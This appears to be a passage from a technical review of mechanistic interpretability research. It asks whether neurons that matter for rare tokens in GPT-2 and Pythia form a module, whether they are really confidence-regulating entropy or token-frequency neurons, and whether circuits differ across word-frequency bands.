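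A better test would divide up the whole layer first and then see where the specialised neurons fall. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) did this for functions unrelated to rare tokens. In each MLP they studied in T5, an ordinary transformer, they sorted all the neurons into 16 groups by how they were related. For each function, they then took the 1% of neurons whose activations best predicted the right answer and checked whether some groups contained more of them than chance would allow. For classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, 12% of the groups did, compared with 0.7% of randomly formed groups.

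The same method could test whether the plateau neurons form a module, but maximising $Q$ would be a poor way to divide the layer. It tends to merge small communities in a large graph, and a plateau of 20 neurons in a layer of 6,400 would be very small.

### Do they activate together?

Liu and colleagues used effective dimension to measure how much a group of neurons activates together. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the group's activations vary most, and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives a ratio, which is 0.1 for ten neurons that always rise and fall together and 0.95 for 100 independent neurons with equal variance.

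Across the five models, the ratio was 0.72 to 0.81 for plateau neurons and 0.82 to 0.90 for random ones. The gap was largest in Pythia-2.8B (0.72 against 0.89) and smallest in GPT-2 Large (0.77 against 0.82). The lower ratio suggests some coordination among plateau neurons, but most of their variation is still spread over many directions.

Unequal variance could produce the same pattern without any coordination. If 20 of 100 independent neurons varied 20 times as much as the others, the ratio would fall from 0.95 to 0.76. This is plausible given how Liu and colleagues chose the plateau neurons. Mean ablation has a larger effect on neurons whose activation strays far from its average, so the ranking favours neurons with high variance, and a few of these may dominate the group. Scaling every neuron to the same variance before the analysis would remove the influence of these differences.

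The evidence from pairs of neurons is less consistent. In the main text of *Emergent Specialization*, neurons within the boosting and suppressing groups have an average cosine similarity of about 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. The appendix gives correlations between activations, and these are about a tenth as large:

| Model | Boosting | Suppressing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
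| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

In both Pythia models and GPT-2 XL, the correlations are higher in the influential groups. Liu and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent, but in GPT-2 Small the three groups are practically equal, and in GPT-2 Large the random neurons have the highest value. Even the highest correlation in the table, 0.052, means that one neuron's activation accounts for less than 0.3% of the variance in another's.

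The two measures can differ this much because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation and cosine similarity does not. Two neurons that are both usually active have a positive cosine similarity even if they rise and fall independently. If each neuron's average is 0.83 times its standard deviation, the similarity is 0.41 even when the correlation is zero. The high cosine similarity may therefore show only that influential neurons tend to have averages well away from zero. "Co-activation" normally means rising and falling together, which correlation measures better.

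The correlations also do not support the claim that rare-token neurons "avoid" activating with other neurons. Avoidance would make the correlations between the influential and random groups clearly negative, but they range from −0.004 to 0.006, which suggests that the two groups are unrelated.

These figures may even reflect a weak module in Pythia-410M. The boosting and suppressing neurons have a correlation of 0.040 with each other, but only about 0.005 with random neurons. The clustering test should have looked for this pattern of greater similarity within a group than across its boundary, although the difference here is tiny. The same pattern appears in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, but it isn't evidence of a rare-token module there, because two groups of random neurons are more strongly correlated with each other (0.023 and 0.016) than the boosting and suppressing neurons are (0.021 and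 0.010).

### Do rare tokens reach them by a separate route?

A module with its own route of access would need something to direct rare tokens to it. Liu looked for such a mechanism in the attention heads and found that attention patterns for rare and common tokens were correlated at 0.89. Attention was also about equally concentrated for both, with a Gini coefficient of 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones. The coefficient is 0 when a head spreads its attention evenly and approaches 1 when it attends to a single position. *Distributed Specialization* gives the same figures and margins of error, although it defines rare tokens differently, so the two sets of results should probably count as one measurement.

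Liu then removed attention heads and measured the activation of the plateau neurons.

| Removed | Pythia-410M | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| The head with the largest effect | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| A part other than attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

In their conference abstract, Liu and colleagues describe these changes as effects on performance, but they measured the neurons' activation, not how well the model predicts rare tokens.

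Liu concludes that the plateau neurons combine signals from many heads. The best evidence is that the most influential head had hardly more effect than a random one. The contrast between that head's 8% effect and the 42% effect of all the heads in the layer is weaker evidence than it seems. Pythia-410M has 16 heads per layer, so an equal share of 42% would be 2.6% per head, and a random head had nearly three times that effect. The effects of different heads must therefore overlap.

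In *Distributed Specialization*, the random head had a slightly larger effect than the selected head in all five models. This should not happen if Liu and colleagues selected the heads with the largest effect, so either they used another criterion or the table has an error.

These tests could miss several kinds of selective routing. Liu reports one change in activation for each removal, not separate changes for rare and common tokens, so a head that fed the plateau only when a rare token was due could look the same as one that always fed it a little. The average correlation could also hide an exception. If 49 of the 50 heads in the last two layers of GPT-2 XL had a correlation of 0.90 and one had 0.10, the average would still be 0.88.

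Two heads with similar attention patterns don't necessarily pass on similar information either. The patterns show which positions a head attends to, but the information it passes on depends on its values too, which the comparison leaves out. It is also unclear which positions the comparison covers. The plateau neurons matter when the model predicts a rare token, before that token appears in the text. A head's attention pattern after the token appears would reveal little about how the model predicted it.

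The tests also cover only some of the layers. Liu and colleagues examined the heads in the last two layers. Liu removed heads in layers 20 to 30, which in Pythia-410M can only mean the last four of its 24 layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the same range leaves out the early layers and the 17 closest to the plateau neurons. Both studies would miss a head in an early layer that attends to rare words. The signal also doesn't have to pass through attention. An earlier MLP could write it into the residual stream at the same position, and the plateau neurons could pick it up through their input weights.

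### Groups that span several layers

All these tests look for a module inside one MLP. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched across layers without deciding in advance what each group of neurons should do. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B contributed to the model's top prediction and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. They built a graph linking neurons that scored highly on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. They then divided the graph using the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain, with a criterion that can find small communities in place of $Q$.

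Shilov and colleagues then tested each group on new prompts. A group counted as necessary if removing it substantially changed the model's prediction. It counted as sufficient if the prediction stayed nearly the same when they kept the group and removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. They measured changes in the prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. These tests check whether neurons work as a unit more directly than any clustering score does.

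One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when the six were kept and the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers were removed, except for four that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of all prompts. The group is scattered across layers but separable from the neurons around it, so finding that neurons are spread out does not rule out a functional unit. However, Shilov and colleagues did not look for a dedicated route to the group.

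The six neurons can also substitute for one another. On a sample of prompts, the strongest one alone preserved most of the group's effect, yet removing only that neuron barely changed the prediction. The plateau papers ranked neurons by removing them one at a time, which would give every member of such a group a low score, so they may have missed neurons that matter for rare tokens only as a group. Liu acknowledges that ablation can overlook such redundancy. Not every group is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

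Groups like these account for only part of what the model does. With up to 128 neurons per group, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller run, the groups they had found did this on 9.9% of prompts and groups with shuffled members on 2.9%, so some of the matches come from testing thousands of candidates. Prompts without a matching group may depend on more widely spread computation, or the method may have missed the group.

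Shilov and colleagues did not sort their results by token frequency, and they left out the last two layers, where small groups of neurons were harder to isolate. Their study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the plateau in the last MLP. The nearest parallel in their results is a type of group that suppresses one particular word. For example, removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74 on one prompt. About a fifth of the groups they classified suppress a token in this way. If rare tokens depend on many small groups like this, each tied to a few words, a search for a single rare-token module would find nothing.

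They also suggest that training may reserve small groups for computations that are frequent and need exact answers, such as grammatical agreement. This is almost the reverse of the idea that rare cases need specialised neurons. They did not test their suggestion, and their method finds frequent behaviours more easily than rare ones.

### From organisation to origin

Even a clear finding that the rare-token neurons are not a module would not show that training created them, because training can also produce modules. Zhang and colleagues found hardly any functional groups in T5 with random weights. When they trained the model from scratch, the groups' functions had largely settled after about 15% of the training steps, while individual neurons' functions took about 75%. The architecture did not provide for these groups, so modular organisation is not a sign of built-in design.

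A $Q$ close to the random baseline also doesn't show that training spread the capacity through the layer. An untrained layer would probably look "distributed" in the same tests, because nothing in its random weights would make its most influential neurons cluster. Only a comparison between checkpoints, like the one that showed the plateau growing, can distinguish training that spread the capacity from training that did nothing.

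## Do these neurons serve rare tokens or regulate confidence?

A neuron that regulates a model's confidence could look like a rare-token specialist even if it has nothing to do with rarity, because it matters most when predictions are bad, and models often predict rare tokens badly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo and colleagues, reports such neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 and Pythia models, where Liu and colleagues later found the plateau. The plateau studies take their ablation method from Stolfo's paper. The two groups of neurons may overlap, but nobody appears to have published a comparison.

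### Why rare tokens react more to any ablation

The loss is more sensitive to the correct token's logit when the model gave that token a low probability. Writing the loss in terms of the logits, where $z_t$ is the logit of the correct token $t$, shows why:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p_t = -z_t + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1 .$$

Rare tokens tend to have low probabilities, so ablating almost any neuron tends to change the loss more on them than on common tokens.

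The difference in sensitivity is limited, because models are unsure of most tokens. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports a median loss of 1.01 nats for GPT-2 XL on The Pile. That corresponds to a probability of 0.36 and a slope of size 0.64. The slope's size can't exceed 1, so the loss on a token with a probability near zero would be only about 1.6 times as sensitive as the loss on the median token.

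A sensitivity factor that is the same for every neuron also cannot create a plateau, because on logarithmic scales it moves the whole influence curve up without changing its shape. A plateau that appears only for rare tokens requires some neurons to gain more influence than others when the prediction is poor. This follows from the formulas, but nobody has published a test of it on the plateau neurons. By this argument, the alternative explanation needs neurons that affect poor predictions in particular, and Stolfo and colleagues describe two kinds that could do this.

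### Entropy neurons

Entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, measures how spread out a prediction is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Entropy neurons change entropy but have little effect on which token is most likely.

Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This was puzzling at first because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights unless they are useful. Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional final vector make almost no difference to the logits after the unembedding. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into this near-null space.

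Entropy neurons affect the prediction indirectly, through the final LayerNorm, which brings the vector to a standard scale. Suppose an entropy neuron adds a component that is half as long as the rest of the vector and at right angles to it. The vector becomes 12% longer, so LayerNorm shrinks it more, and the differences between logits become about 11% smaller. The tokens keep their ranking, but their probabilities become more even.

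Stolfo and colleagues measured this route by ablating each neuron twice, once letting LayerNorm's scale adjust and once holding it fixed. Fixing the scale removed about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. It made no significant difference for randomly chosen neurons.

A short derivation shows why entropy neurons could produce a plateau for rare tokens. If ablation multiplies all logits by $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss changes by

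$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \varepsilon\Big(\sum_j p_j z_j - z_t\Big) = \varepsilon\,(\mathcal{L} - H).$$

$H$ is the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right, so the effect depends on how far the actual loss is above or below $H$. At an entropy of 2.9 nats, about the average Baroni and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Medium, increasing the logits by 1% raises the loss by about 0.08 nats on a token whose loss was 11 and lowers it by about 0.02 on a token whose loss was 1. The first effect is more than four times as large as the second, while the ordinary sensitivity factor differs by a factor of only 1.6 between these tokens. Entropy neurons could therefore place above other neurons in a ranking based on rare tokens, even if they contain no information about any rare word. This too is a derivation, not a published result.

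It does match what Stolfo and colleagues saw in neuron 11.2378 of GPT-2 Small (layer 11, position 2378), which makes predictions less confident. When they capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted well and rose on confident mistakes. In one example, the model wrongly expected "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in loss. In repeated text, where models become very confident, capping this neuron reduced the entropy by up to 70%.

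Liu and colleagues reapply LayerNorm after each ablation, so their influence scores would include effects like these. However, entropy neurons are weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2. If these neurons accounted for the whole plateau, we would expect it to be weaker in Pythia too. Liu and colleagues report a plateau in both families but do not compare its strength.

### A mechanism that needs both LayerNorm and training

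Baroni and colleagues tested how far entropy neurons depend on LayerNorm by removing its nonlinear part from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm recalculates at every position with a constant. They changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each change so it could adapt. The resulting models performed almost as well as the originals.

In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons had the strongest characteristics of entropy neurons before and after LayerNorm was removed. Ablating any of them raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Further training with LayerNorm in place weakened their effect but did not eliminate it. The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats. Baroni and colleagues think the disappearance of the entropy neurons' effect explains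 only part of this overconfidence, because the rest of the model also had to adapt to vectors of varying length.

The architecture includes LayerNorm but doesn't reserve any neurons or directions for regulating confidence. Training creates both the near-null space and the neurons that write into it, and the training settings affect the result. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and found that the version trained with dropout had a more pronounced near-null space. Entropy neurons therefore emerge from training, but they work only because LayerNorm rescales the final vector.

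If plateau neurons are entropy neurons, the evidence that training creates the plateau would still hold, but the neurons would have a different function from the one their name suggests. Researchers could test this directly with the modified GPT-2 models, which Baroni and colleagues released along with versions that had the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm. If entropy neurons produce the plateau, it should be much weaker in the models without LayerNorm.

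Two papers from 2025 suggest that the mechanism also appears in newer models and extends beyond single neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into many directions. Some directions in the near-null space changed the entropy through RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm, but others there had almost no effect. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after the training that turns them into assistants.

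Entropy neurons may also influence more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating them changed whether a model relied on the prompt or on knowledge stored in its weights, and the effect was greater than for typical sets of random neurons. A large effect on rare tokens could therefore come from a change in how much the model copies from the prompt.

### Token-frequency neurons

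Stolfo and colleagues also discovered neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. They defined a frequency direction in the space of logits, with one entry per token:

$$v_j = \ln f_j - \overline{\ln f},$$

where $f_j$ is the token's share of the training text and the bar denotes an average over the vocabulary. Moving the logits along $v$ makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. Moving them the other way does the reverse.

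To test whether a neuron acted through this direction, they ablated the neuron and then restored the logits' component along $v$ to its original value. If this removed most of the neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron had been acting mainly through frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B, the strongest of these neurons lost about 60% of their effect. A few others had a larger effect once the frequency component was fixed, so their effect through frequency had opposed their other effects.

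Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M comes closest to being a rare-token neuron, because it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. As it becomes more active, the model's prediction moves closer to the overall token frequencies and becomes less confident. This is surprising, because we would expect a move towards the overall frequencies to favour common tokens. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that the neuron partly corrects this.

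Such a neuron tends to have a large influence on rare tokens because they are rare. If ablation adds $\varepsilon v_j$ to every logit, the loss changes by approximately $\varepsilon(\sum_j p_j v_j - v_t)$. Suppose the average log frequency of the model's prediction equals that of the token ranked 100th on the idealised Zipf curve. If the correct token has rank 10,000, the loss changes by $4.6\,\varepsilon$. If it has rank 50, the magnitude of the change is only $0.7\,\varepsilon$. Unlike the effect of an entropy neuron, this difference doesn't depend on how well the model predicted either token.

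The neuron meets the definition of rare-token specialisation used so far, because it matters more for rare tokens. But it acts on the whole vocabulary at once and doesn't distinguish between rare words of the same frequency. It could make "quokka" more likely in a sentence about Australian animals, but it would give equally rare words the same boost, so the model would still need other components to choose the right one. This is a much weaker kind of specialisation than the separate memory for rare patterns that Liu and colleagues suggest the plateau might be.

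### Frequency effects beyond single neurons

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, a group with no members in common with the plateau papers, trace frequency effects to a single direction in the space of the model's final vector. They found it in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Feeding this direction through the unembedding approximately reproduces the token frequencies. The amount of it in the final vector, $\lambda$, acts as an exponent:

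$$P(w \mid \text{context}) \propto f(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w).$$

$L(w)$ is the part of the prediction that comes from the rest of the vector. Token frequency has its full weight at $\lambda = 1$ and none at $\lambda = 0$, while negative values favour rare tokens. In shuffled text, $\lambda$ remained high. In coherent text, it started high and fell as the model read more, becoming negative in Llama-3.1-70B once there was enough context. A model can therefore favour rare tokens as a group just by relying less on its default.

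According to *The Direction of Ignorance*, token-frequency neurons are one of several kinds of component that write into this direction. Researchers could check whether the plateau neurons also do so by measuring how much of their output weights lies along it. But the frequency fit leaves out the rarest 30% of the vocabulary. If the 15th percentile in *Distributed Specialization* is a percentile of vocabulary entries, all of that paper's rare tokens fall outside the fit.

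The timing doesn't match well either. The direction is absent at initialisation and largely in place after a few thousand training steps, while the plateau is most pronounced late in training. The two could still be connected, because neurons could learn to write into an existing direction later.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found a related mechanism in individual coordinates of the last layer's output. Between 4 and 38 coordinates per model had extreme values on most inputs. When they set the 36 such coordinates in Pythia-12B to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens it predicted over 50,000 contexts rose from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those coordinates, the model mostly predicted words such as "the" and "a". Five of the eight models tested showed this pattern clearly. A neuron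 that affects these coordinates could change the probability of rare tokens by strengthening or weakening the model's preference for common ones.

### Neurons that detect particular tokens

Some neurons respond to specific words, but they differ from both the plateau neurons and the confidence-regulating ones. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these word-specific neurons in Meta's OPT models, where a neuron is either active or exactly zero. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it responded to between one and five tokens, was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared, and had at least 95% of its activity on them.

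The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors. Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, mostly in small groups of variants such as "school", "School" and "schools". Different layers tended to cover different tokens. Larger models also had more neurons that detected particular sequences of two or three tokens.

These detectors are in the first half of the network and respond to the token the model has just read. The plateau neurons are in the last MLP, and Liu and colleagues selected them for their effect on predicting the next token. More than 80% of the detectors also make the model less likely to predict the token that activates them. A detector for "weather", for example, suppresses "weather" and promotes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions". A detector for a rare word would therefore mostly help the model predict what follows that word rather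 than the word itself.

The examples Voita and colleagues show are everyday words, so they don't establish that rare tokens have dedicated detectors. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated during a run over more than 20 million tokens of text. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in their data. If so, the model may have neurons specialised for rare input that researchers would miss by searching only the last MLP.

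### How to tell the explanations apart

The most important missing control is to compare each rare token with a common one that has the same loss before ablation, and ideally the same entropy. Such common tokens should be easy to find, because a common word in an unexpected place can have a high loss. Nobody has published this comparison for the plateau. Liu and colleagues separated tokens by frequency alone, and Liu doesn't list baseline loss among his matching criteria.

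If equally difficult common tokens showed the same plateau, difficulty would be a better explanation than rarity. If they did not, token-frequency neurons would still be a possible explanation. Researchers could test for these by repeating the ranking with the frequency direction fixed, and for entropy neurons by fixing the LayerNorm scale. In simplified form, the explanations predict different results:

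| If the plateau consists mainly of | Common tokens with equal loss and entropy | LayerNorm scale fixed | Frequency direction fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Similar plateau | Plateau shrinks | Little change |
| Token-frequency neurons | Weaker or no plateau | Little change | Plateau shrinks |
| Neurons tied to particular rare words | No plateau | Little change | Little change |

The published data contain one hint that boosting and suppressing neurons may share a mechanism. In Pythia-410M, the weights of boosting neurons have an average cosine similarity of 0.107 with one another and 0.114 with those of suppressing neurons, compared with about 0.05 for random neurons. Pythia-70M and GPT-2 XL show the same pattern. Boosting and suppressing neurons might therefore act along one shared axis, such as confidence or frequency, and differ in whether they are more or less active than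 average before a rare token. However, the evidence is weak because the similarities are small, random neurons in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large have comparable ones, and Liu and colleagues don't specify whether they compared input or output weights.

The overlap would be fairly easy to check directly, because Stolfo and colleagues used the same influence formula on text from the same corpus, and both groups studied Pythia-410M and GPT-2 Small. Anyone with the plateau ranking could look up neurons 23.417 and 11.2378. Stolfo and colleagues also identified five token-frequency neurons in Pythia-410M. If 70 of the 4,096 neurons in their layer belong to the plateau, and membership is unrelated to token frequency, there is about a 0.3% chance that the plateau includes two or more of the five.

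An overlap of that size would still need to be compared with the overlap for neurons that have equally large effects on common tokens, because influential neurons of any kind are more likely than random ones to appear in the plateau.

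## Do rare and common tokens use different circuits?

The neuron studies covered only the last MLP, but a model could also process rare and common tokens with different combinations of attention heads and MLPs in much earlier layers. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by extracting circuits from Pythia models for words of different frequencies.

### A copying task with rare and common words

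The researchers chose a copying task because they could vary the frequency of the words while keeping the task the same. Each prompt consists of five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and the first five again. For example, a prompt might begin with "lantern gravel mitten orchard pulley walnut", continue with ten other words and end with "lantern gravel mitten orchard pulley". The correct next word is "walnut".

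Transformers usually solve such tasks in two steps. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. An induction head then finds an earlier position whose recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. This procedure does not depend on how common the tokens are.

In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band. The four bands together run from 1.3 to 186 occurrences per million tokens. Each band supplied 703 lowercase words, matched for length across bands. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

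Each word in the lowest band still occurred between about 390,000 and 1.3 million times in Pythia's training text. About 55% of plain whole-word tokens fall within this frequency range and fewer than 5% fall below it, so the band contains both the 15th and the 50th percentiles of these tokens. If the plateau papers calculate percentiles over vocabulary entries, the band mixes tokens that *Distributed Specialization* treats as rare with tokens it treats as common.

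### Extracting the circuits

In these circuits, a node is an attention head or a whole MLP. An edge means that one component reads what another has written to the residual stream. Pythia-410M has 80,581 edges, and the ACDC algorithm prunes them one at a time.

For each prompt, the researchers prepared a corrupted version in which random words from the same band replace the five repeated ones, so that nothing indicates what to copy. To test an edge, ACDC replaces the signal it carries with the signal from the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge for good if

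$$D(C\setminus\{e\}) - D(C) < \tau .$$

Here $C$ is the current circuit, $e$ is the edge, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's. The paper's formula compares the whole divergence with $\tau$, but the finished circuits have divergences of 0.21 to 0.71, more than 100 times the thresholds, so ACDC must have compared $\tau$ with the increase in divergence from removing $e$.

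The experiment covered five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and five conditions, with three word samples per condition, which gave 75 circuits. Removing a circuit's edges reduced the model's copying accuracy to zero or nearly zero, so the circuits contained connections that the task needs.

Edge Pruning, a different method from ACDC, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that the method's circuits vary little in size and accuracy when the learning starts from different random values. But two circuits can match on both measures and share few edges, so this consistency does not show that a task has only one circuit.

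### Circuits that look specialised

In the four larger models, the circuits for the lowest band were bigger than those for the highest. In Pythia-1.4B, the lowest-band circuits had 2,567 edges on average, 27% more than the 2,024 for the highest band. Pythia-70M showed the opposite pattern. Circuit size did not differ significantly across bands in any model after correction for multiple tests.

The bands also affected which edges ACDC kept. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. Same-band circuits overlapped more in all five models, and the difference was statistically reliable in each, but it was only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points. Circuits extracted with different words from the same band therefore varied almost as much as circuits from different bands.

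These repeated circuits worked about equally well on each other's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If a model has several routes that can do the same job, small differences between prompts can change which ones ACDC keeps and which it discards.

### Do the circuits work on each other's words?

If the differences between bands reflected specialisation, a circuit should lose accuracy on words from other bands. The table compares circuits for rarer words (the two lower bands) with circuits for more common words (the two higher bands). The figures for matching words are averages of the paper's accuracies for individual bands.

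| Model | Rarer words, rarer-word circuits | Rarer words, commoner-word circuits | Commoner words, commoner-word circuits | Commoner words, rarer-word circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 29.6% | 29.3% | 48.3% | 43.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 90.1% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 91.8% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.1% | 91.7% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 92.0% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 92.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 82.9% | 71.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |

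Circuits transfer well, but not completely, between more common and rarer words. In the four larger models, circuits extracted for more common words score 4 to 11 points lower on rarer words than the circuits extracted for those rarer words. The loss in the other direction is at most 2 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones.

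The trend towards larger circuits did not clearly continue among even rarer words, which occur 0.4 to 1.3 times per million. Only 97 lowercase words were available in this range, too few to match for length. In Pythia-160M, their circuits had 1,278 to 1,334 edges, fewer than the average of 1,451 for the lowest-frequency of the four main bands.

The researchers then tested edges instead of whole circuits. They started from a universal core, the edges found in the circuits for all five conditions, and added what they call band-specific edges. Transfer efficiency compares the resulting gains in accuracy:

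$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the condition the edges came from}} .$$

A value of 1 means the edges help equally everywhere, and a value near 0 means they are specialised. The results were 81% in Pythia-70M and 93% to 97% in the larger models.

However, the test probably added every edge outside the core, not only those unique to one condition. In every model, the reported gains equal the accuracy of the complete circuits minus that of the core, to within rounding. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the core scores 12.4%, the complete circuits score 87.9% on their own condition and 85.6% on the others, and the published gains are 75.6 and 73.3 points. The added edges would then include some that several conditions share, which we would expect to transfer.

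Removing edges that few conditions share provides better evidence. When the researchers kept only edges found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the universal core and the full circuit in models above 70M parameters. Edges unique to one band are therefore dispensable. This larger core may still contain some connections that mainly help with rarer words, because an edge could qualify by appearing in the low, medium and control circuits but in neither of the high-frequency ones.

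The result also depends on testing individual edges. Circuit studies often keep every outgoing connection of the selected components instead, and doing so raises the universal core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B from 12.4% to 97.4%.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call a difference in structure without a corresponding difference in function "phantom specialization". Their results suggest that most of the differences between frequency bands are of this kind, although the table does not rule out a modest real effect on rarer words.

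### How small a difference could the tests detect?

In the edge test, the gain was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points larger on the edges' own condition, a significant advantage in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the ablation method, because the advantage disappeared when they set the missing signals to zero. But zero ablation reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the three largest models, so no advantage could have appeared there.

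Mean ablation preserved more accuracy, so there was more to compare. The advantage was not significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 5 to 7 points, which is more than under the original method. These results are too noisy to establish specialisation or rule it out.

The researchers estimate that the main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This estimate may be optimistic because it treats the comparisons as independent, although many share the same circuits and words.

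A positive control showed that the method can detect strong specialisation. The control used the researchers' small transformers that copy from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another. In one of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three of its four layers reduced copying accuracy from 100% to zero and left recall intact. Ablating the MLPs in those layers reduced recall to 20% and hardly affected copying. The circuits ACDC found for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −0.06.

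The control is a fairly easy case because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs, and the researchers excluded a model whose recall also used attention. It therefore does not show that the method would detect a few specialised neurons inside an MLP that both circuits use.

Another test inserted the residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models with more than 70M parameters, this produced the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within a band. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so a swap could succeed even if the model used different circuits for the two bands.

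### A second task: subject-verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main circuit tests on subject-verb agreement. In the prompt "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is" even though the nearer noun is singular. In the corrupted prompt, "curtain" replaces "curtains". They drew the nouns from three frequency bands and matched word lengths across the bands.

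Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, and Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did significantly better on their own band, by 1.9 points. Edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all the accuracy. However, the circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. The need for a larger circuit therefore seems specific to the copying task rather than common to rare words in general.

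### Copying still gets worse for rare words

A single circuit could copy all tokens but copy some less accurately than others. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu and colleagues (2025) introduced the copying task and found that accuracy declines for rare tokens, although the rule is the same. They used a token's number in the vocabulary as a rough substitute for its frequency.

When Bayat Makou and colleagues counted frequencies in the training text, they found a large decline in accuracy only in Pythia-70M, from 67.0% in the highest band to 30.1% in the lowest. The larger models scored at least 92.9% in every band, and the differences between bands were not significant. But high accuracy can make differences in errors look small. In all five models, the error rate was at least twice as high in the lowest band as in the highest. In Pythia-1.4B, it was 4.1% in the lowest band and 0.6% in the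 highest.

The gap was wider on a shorter task that gave less evidence that the model should copy. The prompt listed four words and then repeated the first two, and the model had to predict the third. Pythia-1.4B got 68.9% right in the lowest band and 86.8% in the highest. After two worked examples, the scores rose to 96.0% and 98.2%. Scrambled examples of the same length did not help, so the improvement came from the repeated pattern in the worked examples. Larger models may therefore be able to copy rare words but be slower to start copying them, although scores this close to 100% cannot differ by much.

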